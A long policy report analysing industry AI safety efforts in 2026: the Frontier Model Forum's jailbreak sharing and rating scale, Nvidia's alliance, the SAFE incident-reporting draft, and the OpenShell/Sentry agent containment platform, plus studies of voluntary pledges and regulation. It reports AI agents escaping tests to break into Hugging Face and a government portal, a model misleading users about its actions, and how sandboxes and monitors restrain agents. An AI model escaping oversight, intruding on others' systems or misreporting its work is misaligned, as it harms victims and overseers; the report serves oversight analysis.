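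According to a 2024 copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale to join. It must publicly acknowledge the models' risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. It must also support outside research, take part in the Forum's activities and help fund it for at least three years.

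These are conditions of entry, and the Forum describes no later check on whether members still meet them and no penalty for those that don't. The conditions are also fairly easy to meet. Amazon and Meta joined before either had published a safety framework. Four members had weakened their pause commitments by July 2026, but that doesn't break the rule on safety reviews, which says only that a review "may" delay a release. The Forum asks for a safety record before admitting a company, so its choice of members partly explains their higher scores on the White House scorecard.

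### Sharing dangerous findings between competitors

The Forum's most distinctive output is a voluntary agreement, which all six members signed in March 2025, to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to bypass its safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into or manipulate a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

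A company that discovers a jailbreak has good reason to want an agreed channel for sharing it with competitors, whose models may be vulnerable to the same technique. Publishing the jailbreak would also inform attackers, and exchanging technical details privately could raise antitrust problems or give away trade secrets. The Forum spent a year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tried out some briefings. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

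The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members had told each other about flaws and shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published three months later, made a stronger claim, crediting the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document identifies an improvement, the model it applied to or the company that made it.

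The claim may well be true. Members have good reason to keep quiet about a flaw that attackers could still use, but much less reason once everyone has fixed it. Software companies routinely describe security flaws after releasing a fix, so the Forum could do the same without helping attackers much.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that testers ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They found no universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of harmful request) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developing one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58. Anthropic and OpenAI are Forum members and xAI isn't, but a single round of tests can't show whether membership led to stronger safeguards or companies with stronger safeguards were more likely to join.

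Some of the successful attacks used techniques that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. At least some of the difference between the models therefore came from how developers used public information, which a private channel wouldn't change. Strong results may not last. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

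### Cooperation against copying

The most specific reported use of the Forum's channel concerns *adversarial distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. The copy gains much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited unnamed people who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

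US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

Copying is a safety problem too. In June 2026, Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so attackers who use an openly released copy have no safeguards to get round (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). But the companies would have much the same commercial reason to prevent copying even if every copy were safe.

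Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also working on the problem separately, and each had published material about distillation in February, two months before the Bloomberg report. The Forum probably helped them exchange information, but nobody appears to have published an example of a copying attempt that the cooperation stopped.

The companies seem unsure what the law allows. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

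### Reports and a scale for rating jailbreaks

The Forum has published short briefs since 2024 and a series of technical reports on safety frameworks since April 2025. The reports cover testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, designing safeguards and using outside assessors.

The Frontier Model Forum's publications mostly describe what members do and don't require anything of them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes an evaluation, which is one structured test, from an assessment, which combines several tests with an analysis of the results. It also notes that developers use different methods, partly because their resources differ. The Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards "being employed or researched" by members, and their known limits. That would include a safeguard that a member had only tried in a laboratory.

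The first technical report appeared two months after the Seoul deadline, too late to shape members' first safety frameworks. Earlier briefs may have helped shape them. All six members' frameworks contain capability thresholds, compared with three of the six non-member frameworks that METR lists. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have copied the thresholds directly from the other three members' frameworks.

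The May 2026 brief covers three mechanisms: information sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary; incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a particular event; and incident response, in which the company contains the damage and recovers from it. The Forum also describes its own information sharing and gives advice on designing all three. For reporting, it recommends defining incidents narrowly, with advice from the companies that would have to report them, and setting deadlines that leave time for analysis. It thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses.

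The Forum has reasonable arguments for this. An authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one, and companies will share less if telling a competitor about a flaw also creates a duty to tell a regulator. But suppose an AI agent tries to break into another company's computers and a filter happens to stop it. Under the Forum's approach, that would probably be a near miss, so the developer might tell only its competitors, and the public would learn only about attempts that succeeded.

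In autumn 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each score runs from zero to three and that the first matters most. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic might score zero on the first, because attackers can already buy that service.

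Companies that use the scale could fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. But a jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to the help attackers can already get. If a careless developer releases a model that freely helps with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a careful developer's model scores lower. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a competitor's risky release has the same weakness.

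The idea may have come from Anthropic, which published a draft scale in July 2026. It had developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme to help defenders find security flaws. Tom's Hardware found the two scales strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped the Forum's version. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

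### The research fund

The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023, pools $12 million from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors. The annual report lists the donors but not how much each gave. That $12 million is less than half of what Google alone reported contributing to media literacy and fact-checking in its account of the 2024 election accord.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. The first round of grants paid $4 million to 12 recipients. A second round, in November 2025, awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biological and cyber risks, AI agents and synthetic content.

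Outsiders can see what some of this money paid for. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with images from real experiments. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. A second grantee wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025, it was still reviewing whether publishing them would be dangerous.

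The fund may have changed practice more than the technical reports did, because a developer can run a finished test on its next model. It also paid for some work that companies might not have funded alone, since a test that every developer can use gives none of them an advantage. But governments or other donors could have paid for the same tests, and the Forum doesn't report which companies have used them.

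### How far the outputs reach

| Output | Furthest step that public evidence supports | What would be evidence of a further step |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports and briefs, including the May 2026 brief | One: published documents | A member changes a test or safeguard and credits a report |
| Information-sharing agreement | Two: a procedure exists; the Forum claims improvements but names none | A flaw that a member fixed because another member warned it |
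| AI Safety Fund | Two: tests exist for developers to use | A company adds a safeguard because of a result |
| Cooperation against copying | Three: members are using the procedure, according to unnamed sources | An attempt that members detected and blocked together |
| Jailbreak rating scale | One: a first version | Assessors agree on scores and companies fix the worst jailbreaks first |

### Arguments for and against the Forum

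The best argument for the Forum is that nobody else was in a position to build its channel for sharing information between companies. Governments can receive reports from companies, but they can't easily get engineers from competing companies to compare attacks. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment by a supporter, suggests that companies' legal and communications staff may be more willing to approve sharing safety research with competitors than with the public. Meserole also argues that building on existing relationships is faster than starting new institutions.

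A common vocabulary can help lawmakers too. NIST, the US standards agency, has posted a Forum summary of how sharing differs from reporting, and the Forum has commented on several of NIST's drafts. This gives the industry influence over the terms of any future rules. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but its members can still lobby for themselves.

The commenter also points out the agreement's main weakness. Its full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces it. Members could sign it and share very little, and the Forum may not be able to do much about this alone because antitrust law limits how far an industry body can discipline its members.

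Three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now want to create another body to set AI standards. OpenAI confirmed the plan in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model is FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves and which can fine and expel its members. The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027.

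The plan suggests that the founders don't think the Forum can do this job in its current form. But FINRA's penalties get much of their force from the federal regulator that oversees it. A copy of FINRA without government oversight would lack the kind of backing that seems to have made the nuclear industry's institute effective.

### What the Forum would need to publish

The Forum could give outsiders much better evidence without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish the text of the agreement, including any consequences for members that don't take part. It could also report each year how many items members shared in each category, how many concerned copying, and how many led to a fix.

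Suppose, to use invented numbers, the Forum reported that members shared 50 jailbreaks in a year, that 30 of them worked on another member's model, and that the affected companies blocked 24 of those within a month. Readers could see that members had acted on the warnings but would learn nothing about the techniques. A count of items shared would be much less useful on its own, because it would rise even if the reports were trivial.

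These figures would not show whether the companies would have found the same flaws themselves. The Forum could find out, because it plans to extend the sharing to companies that aren't members. If it admitted them in stages, testers could try the same jailbreaks on the models of companies that had joined and those still waiting. Faster fixes among the first group would be good evidence that the sharing works, especially if the Forum chose the order at random. A government testing body could do the counting where the details are too sensitive for the Forum to publish.

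## The Nvidia-led alliance and agent safety platform of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings in private, so outsiders can't see whether anyone acts on them. Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market and isn't a Forum member, organised a much larger group in the summer of 2026 around software that anyone can download and inspect.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Nvidia and its partners then announced an alliance (27 July), a draft system for reporting incidents (4 August), a platform for controlling AI agents (28 September) and a hardware design to run it on (21 October).

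### An alliance with few obligations

The Open Secure AI Alliance appeared six days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* (Raj) names 37 founding members, including Cisco, IBM, the Linux Foundation (a non-profit that hosts open-source projects) and Hugging Face itself. The members said they aimed to build and share open-source tools for securing AI. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

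Members take on almost no duties. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance invites them to contribute tools or research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. The site sets no conditions on how they build or release AI. The Forum, by contrast, asks applicants for published risk guidelines and safety reviews that might delay a release. IBM, Mistral and Samsung joined the alliance, although METR had found at the end of 2025 that none of them had published the safety framework they promised at Seoul.

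The alliance got companies to contribute working code, which takes more effort than signing a pledge. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists contributions from about twenty members. Uber, for instance, published key parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what its agents did, which covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. But some of the tools were already public. Microsoft had released PyRIT, its toolkit for red-teaming AI systems, in 2024, and Amazon had released Cedar, a language for writing access rules, in 2023. The alliance can take credit only for gathering such tools in one place.

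Shared code also needs someone to check it. SiliconANGLE reported that Frank Dickson, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, called the open-source model "a little bit fraught" because it relies on contributions, largely from volunteers. He thought it might help if contributors signed their code cryptographically.

### Which developers joined

The developers whose agents had caused the trouble did not join the alliance. The enlarged member list in its founding statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

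| Developer | Member of the alliance? | Named as a partner in the September platform? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| Microsoft | Founder | Yes |
| SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models | Founder | Yes |
| Amazon | Joined on 4 August | No |
| Mistral | Joined after the launch | No |

The last column relies on the summary of Nvidia's announcement, which names only 18 of the more than 100 partners. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that a company isn't a partner, except for OpenAI, whose absence the press confirmed.

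None of the absent companies seems to have explained its decision. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have wanted to endorse the founding statement, which warns against leaving defence to "a few opaque systems", an unflattering description of their products. Meta's absence is more surprising, because it had signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models the week before.

Anthropic never joined the alliance, but it became a partner in the platform between July and September. This suggests that a company may want to use Nvidia's engineering without supporting its politics.

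### A draft system for reporting incidents

On 4 August, alliance members published a proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report incidents involving AI agents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes confidential reporting, joint analysis "focused on learning rather than blame", and published recommendations that organisations can test. No single company would control the findings.

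Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists what members would have to report, including an AI system that gets into someone else's system without permission, one that breaches confidential information, and one that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. Members would also have to report some near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used and the permissions it had.

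| What a member would do | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send the exchange a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| Report on fixes | 90 days |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive's account of the same draft. The draft's terms are much firmer than those of the Paris Call, whose signatories committed to no deadline for reporting incidents. The draft also rules out lack of intent as an excuse, which developers might well use. It states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report a break-in even if its agent mistook the target for a simulation.

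OpenAI's handling of another incident shows how much difference such deadlines could make. One of its agents got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government at least ten days later, on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox.

However, a deadline would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and its effect also depends on when the count begins. In October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" it has identified something, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A company that counted four business days from that point could investigate for weeks and still report on time. Lehane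 accepted that OpenAI should have been faster, but he did not commit to a timeline and said governments should set their own.

### Flight recorders without the protections

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent, which has access to everything the agent does, could serve as the flight recorder.

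The comparison leaves out much of what makes aviation reporting work. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from an AI company, points out that people who report to NASA's system have legally defined immunity from enforcement action, and that NASA removes their identities before storing the reports. SAFE has no such protection, so a member could submit a detailed record of its agent's misconduct and later have a regulator or a victim's lawyers demand the same record.

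Government investigators read flight recorders after a crash, and an airline can't refuse. Under the SAFE draft, government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". The proposal therefore includes the voluntary part of aviation safety but not the immunity that encourages people to use it or the compulsory investigations.

Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers, but the company reporting an attack is usually its victim. A developer reporting to SAFE might instead be admitting that its own product carried out the attack.

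Nobody appears to have adopted SAFE. The draft had no launch date and no way to file a report, and in early September the alliance's website still presented it as a request for comments. By early December there was no sign of a final version, a list of companies that had agreed to follow it, or a report filed under it.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents, along with six incidents it had not previously reported, and wrote that the industry still had no common standard (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Unlike SAFE, OpenAI's framework has no firm deadlines, but SAFE has not produced any disclosures.

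### How OpenShell and Sentry work

On 28 September Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell, which is free software, with a monitoring system called Sentry. Both act from outside the agent to restrict what it can do.

Nvidia's *OpenShell* describes the software's workings, which in outline go like this:

1. The operator writes a policy that lists which files, networks, tools and passwords the agent may use. OpenShell refuses anything not on the list.
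2. A checking program uses formal logic to work out whether the policy grants more than the operator intended. If it does, the program produces a specific example of a forbidden action that the policy would allow.
3. The agent runs in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer. The operating system's core enforces the limits there, including on any program that the agent writes or starts.
4. A separate program, the supervisor, examines each request that the agent sends out. It can let the agent read from a service and stop it from writing to the same one. It also keeps the real passwords and adds them only to approved requests, so the agent never holds them.

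If a company asked an agent to summarise its sales figures, the policy would let the agent read only the sales database. If the agent requested a competitor's private files to improve the summary, the supervisor would refuse, whatever reason the agent gave.

Sentry adds a monitor on a separate chip, Nvidia's BlueField-4, which handles a server's network traffic. An agent that took control of the main computer would still not control the chip monitoring it. According to Nvidia's press release, Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of it trying to cross its boundary. No one outside the company seems to have published a measurement of this response time.

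### The case for limits outside the agent

Developers usually try to make agents safe by training them to behave well and testing whether the training worked. This approach depends on agents behaving in use as they did in the tests, which is doubtful now that models can often tell when they are being tested. A network rule works the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argues that nobody should rely on a model to regulate itself (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026)).

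External limits also add to the benefits of training. As an invented example, suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in one run out of 100, and the limits stop 95% of attempts. The agent then escapes in one run out of 2,000. If better training halves the number of attempts, it escapes in one run out of 4,000.

The arithmetic holds only if the boundary stops the same share of attempts by every agent. A more capable agent may be better at finding holes. OpenShell's sandbox depends on the operating system, and Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws in nearly every major one. This is the best argument for putting Sentry on separate hardware and for not treating either product as a replacement for training.

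Writing the policy is harder than enforcing it. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" in ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026). But he noted that an agent needs real access to be useful, and that working out the minimum access it needs is tricky. OpenShell's logic checker can establish that a policy stays within the limits an operator has set, but not that those limits are appropriate.

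On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Software that blocks every connection by default would probably have prevented this, but somebody has to configure that software too, and a person who wrongly believes that a test is isolated might leave a gap in the software's policy.

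Such a boundary does not prevent other kinds of harm. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users about what it had done, which an agent can do without accessing a forbidden file. Tom's Hardware adds that the platform does nothing about people who deliberately use powerful AI to cause harm, since they would not install it.

### Could it have stopped the break-in?

Nvidia's Boitano said that "from what we know" the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if leading developers had been using it early on to test their models. Some of the coverage stated the claim more strongly. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* uses "could have" in its title but reports that Nvidia said the platform "would have" prevented the attack.

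The claim is plausible, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't attack a company over it. But OpenAI's test environment was already supposed to be secure, and nobody independent appears to have tested whether OpenShell and Sentry would have held where OpenAI's barriers failed. Fernandes commented on the approach but didn't report trying the product. A proper test would involve running the same models on the same task inside Nvidia's system and counting how many got out, which would need OpenAI's cooperation.

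Half of the platform, OpenShell, was also available before the July break-in. *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (Waters, 2026) reported its introduction in March. If developers weren't using it to test their models, it wasn't because the software didn't exist.

### Announced, available and in use

Nvidia's announcements mix finished products with plans, and the difference matters for judging whether anyone's practice changed.

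| Item | Before the break-in | After the break-in | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Introduced in March; integrations with Microsoft, Canonical and Red Hat announced in June | "Broadly available" from 28 September | SpaceXAI uses the platform with coding agents and its Grok models; other companies are integrating it |
| Sentry | Nothing announced | Design announced on 28 September | No customer named |
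| OpenShell Reference Architecture | Nothing announced | "Available now" from 21 October | The banks BBVA and Santander are "exploring" it |
| Alliance members' tools | Many already existed | Members published more code in July and August | Uber runs its system every day |
| SAFE | Nothing announced | Draft published on 4 August | None |

Nvidia (2026) announced the June integrations seven weeks before the break-in, so the alliance can't have caused the integrations. The break-in may have sped up OpenShell's general release, but Nvidia had introduced the product in March and would probably have released it widely by the autumn anyway.

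Nvidia told reporters that more than 100 organisations were using the platform at its launch, according to ETV Bharat. On the same day, Huang used the looser term "over 100 industry partners". Tom's Hardware's descriptions suggest that many partners were still building integrations. For example, SAP was embedding OpenShell in its software for creating agents, and Anthropic was integrating OpenShell and BlueField with Claude Managed Agents, its service for running customers' agents.

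Anthropic's integration is the most interesting, but it applies to agents that Anthropic runs for customers. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during the companies' own tests. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* reports that Boitano, when asked whether either company would use the new system to monitor its training runs, referred the question to them.

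Sentry's status is the least clear. Nvidia called it a "reference system design", a plan that hardware makers and customers can build from. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* reports that the October architecture includes Sentry and is "available now", but a design can be available before anyone has installed a working system. No public account identifies an organisation that relies on Sentry or an agent that it has stopped.

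### What Nvidia stands to gain

OpenShell is free and can be adapted to run on chips from Arm and Intel, but Nvidia promotes it as running best on its own Vera processors. Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4 chips. In the October architecture, the models, the agents and the monitor each run on a different Nvidia product, so every company that adopts the full design becomes an Nvidia hardware customer. Nvidia's claim that Sentry can increase the number of agents a system handles by up to 20% is as much a sales argument as a safety argument.

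Nvidia also gains when open-weight models spread, because a business that downloads a model has to buy or rent the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* notes that Nvidia supplies most of the AI hardware market and wants demand to grow.

On 3 September the company agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main distributor of such models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. According to Huang, Delangue proposed the sale. The deal still needed regulators' approval when Lilly (2026) reported it in *It's Official*.

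If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the company that suffered the break-in Nvidia says its product could have stopped. It will also own another of the five companies that led the drafting of SAFE, which makes the draft's promise of independent governance more important and somewhat harder to believe.

Nvidia's commercial interest in OpenShell does not make the software less effective, and it gives the company a reason to keep maintaining it. But outsiders should treat Nvidia's performance claims as marketing until someone else has checked them. Nvidia's record on voluntary promises is middling. It scored 50% on the White House scorecard, with no points for sharing information about risks, which SAFE is meant to encourage.

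### The message to policymakers

The alliance combined its tools with a political argument. In the founding statement, Nvidia urged policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned that blanket restrictions on them would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had made a similar case in their open letter the previous week.

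The break-in was their best example. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions during the emergency, closed AI tools refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. This is a real drawback of closed models' safeguards.

The example doesn't settle the wider argument. Closed developers could give verified defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with controlled access to Mythos. Attackers, too, can download GLM 5.2. The founding statement acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards. It correctly adds that closed models carry risks too, but doesn't establish which risk is larger.

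The alliance's members don't all want the same thing from governments. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. Meanwhile, Frontier Model Forum members were working together to stop competitors from distilling their models without permission. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups.

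Huang has described AI safety as an engineering problem that developers can solve, and has resisted the idea that it needs more regulation or global coordination. Tom's Hardware reports that he isn't against all regulation but calls the recent demands for it a "distraction". He launched the platform three days after OpenAI announced that it would pause training its most capable models, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a coordinated slowdown, which would probably reduce Nvidia's sales.

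Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that Nvidia was in effect presenting the platform as an alternative to government action, and that this amounted to letting developers police themselves. The criticism applies more to Huang's remarks than to the software, because a government could require developers to contain their agents during tests, and tools such as OpenShell would make that rule easier to follow and inspect.

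Nvidia might profit from a rule like that, since it sells the hardware. Laws limiting training, open-weight models or chip sales would cost it the most, and it has opposed them publicly. Under the theory of forestalling regulation, the platform could improve agent safety and still make some laws less likely. Whether the public gains depends on which laws those are and on how many developers use the platform where it matters.

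### What would count as a change in practice

The best evidence of a change in practice would come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers whose agents escaped. Either could report that it now runs every test of dangerous abilities inside a boundary enforced from outside the agent, whether Nvidia's or its own, and publish how many escapes agents attempted and how many succeeded.

The number of attempts and the number that succeeded both matter. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeded under the old system. If the new system stopped all 40 attempts it faced, luck would be a poor explanation, because an equally weak system would do so only about 1.5% of the time. If it faced only five attempts and stopped them all, the result would be weak evidence of improvement, because the old system would have done the same 59% of the time.

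Even a clear improvement might have nothing to do with Nvidia, because OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their own controls in 2026. No one could credit OpenShell with fewer escapes unless a developer adopted it on a known date and left its other controls unchanged.

Without waiting for the developers, independent researchers can download OpenShell now, offer capable agents a reward for escaping it, and compare the results with those from an ordinary sandbox. Typical administrators should write the test policies, because Nvidia's engineers would probably write better ones than most customers would. Testing Sentry would be harder because it needs Nvidia's hardware.

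The minimum evidence that SAFE changes company practice would be a final text and a list of companies that have agreed to follow it, including at least one whose own agents have broken into someone else's systems. After that, the most informative event would be a report, filed within the four-day limit, of an incident that no victim or journalist had already revealed. The report would be stronger evidence if it came from a company that had never published its own incidents, because OpenAI was already publishing some of its own without SAFE.

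## Experiments, polls and lobbying records on whether voluntary programmes forestall law

Nvidia's alliance paired its security tools with an appeal to policymakers, but a safety programme can forestall regulation only if it makes voters, campaigners or lawmakers less interested in a law. Researchers have tested whether this happens, mostly with environmental programmes. The best evidence on whether AI companies make promises to forestall regulation is their political spending and their statements about bills that would require what they had promised.

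### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra and colleagues studied three groups that might demand a stricter environmental law: US voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked about six issues, including plastic packaging, bluefin tuna and neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that may harm bees. They first asked people whether the government should impose a strict rule, giving an argument on each side. They then asked again, this time telling people to suppose that companies had voluntarily taken a smaller step.

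The rule on cars, for example, would have required every new model to travel at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Companies promised 50 miles per gallon in the strong version of the voluntary programme and 40 in the weak version. The researchers also varied whether all car companies or only half had joined, and measured support for the rule on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table gives the changes in support among activists and officials reported in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). Each person considered three issues, and each range covers the changes for the first, second and third.

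| Group | People | All companies join, strong programme | All join, weak programme | Half join, either programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members and supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| People who had signed a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

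A sample of 1,708 US adults reacted in the same direction, and industry-wide programmes again had the larger effect. But respondents did not distinguish between strong and weak programmes. If voters judge AI pledges the same way, an industry could reduce public demand for a law about as much with a vague promise as with a demanding one, provided every company signed it.

In 2016 the researchers surveyed another 608 officials, this time varying the share of companies that took part.

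| Share of companies taking part | Change in officials' support for the rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1 to −4 |
| 55% | −1 to −2 |
| 75% | −4 to −5 |
| 95% | −7 to −11 |
| 100% | −12 to −16 |

Raising participation from 95% to 100% reduced support for a law by about as much as raising it from 50% to 95%. One company that refuses to join can therefore remove much of the political benefit for the rest, so members have a reason to recruit the last few companies even if those companies do little after joining.

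In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw the effect only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published version they wrote that it was strongest when all companies did. The published wording fits the data better. Some people considered a programme with half the companies after one with all of them, which probably made it look poor by comparison. Among only the first programmes people read about, on the first issue, those with half the companies lowered support by 3 to 8 points among activists and by 4 among officials.

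People asked the same question twice might also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. In 2018 the researchers tested this on about 4,000 more people, asking some of them only once, and found about the same effects.

Based on these results, the Paris Call should do little to reduce demand for AI laws, because neither official list of signatories included Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The White House commitments of July 2023 came closer to covering the whole industry, since they included most of the leading American developers of the time.

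The experiments have two weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, the researchers told people to suppose that companies had taken the step, so participants didn't have to judge whether a promise was empty. Second, a person who becomes less keen on a 60-mile rule after learning that all cars will reach 50 may be reasoning well, since the rule now has less left to achieve, as in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model. The reasoning fails when people give the same credit to a programme that achieves very little, as the public sample seemed to.

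The officials surveyed were also not very representative of the people who would write a national AI law. Only 11% of the first sample (roughly 100 people) and 6% of the second (roughly 36) worked at federal level, and many in the first sat on local councils. The response rate was about 9% for the first survey and 6% for the second.

### Experiments that found little effect or the opposite

A company's voluntary change can also draw attention to a problem or show that fixing it is affordable. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They concluded that public support for a law requiring such changes can rise when companies announce them, though the effect depends on people's politics.

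*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments that used real company pledges and involved more than 2,800 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from choosing the analysis with the most interesting result.

In the first experiment, some people read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. It made the company seem more moral and credible, but did not make it more persuasive when it took a position on the law.

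For the second, Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoid insecticides, an issue that Malhotra and colleagues had used and on which opinions should be easier to move. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees slightly increased support for regulation, by about 3 points out of 100 in a comparison between separate groups and about 5 in a comparison of the same people before and after. Readers were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. The two reactions largely offset each other.

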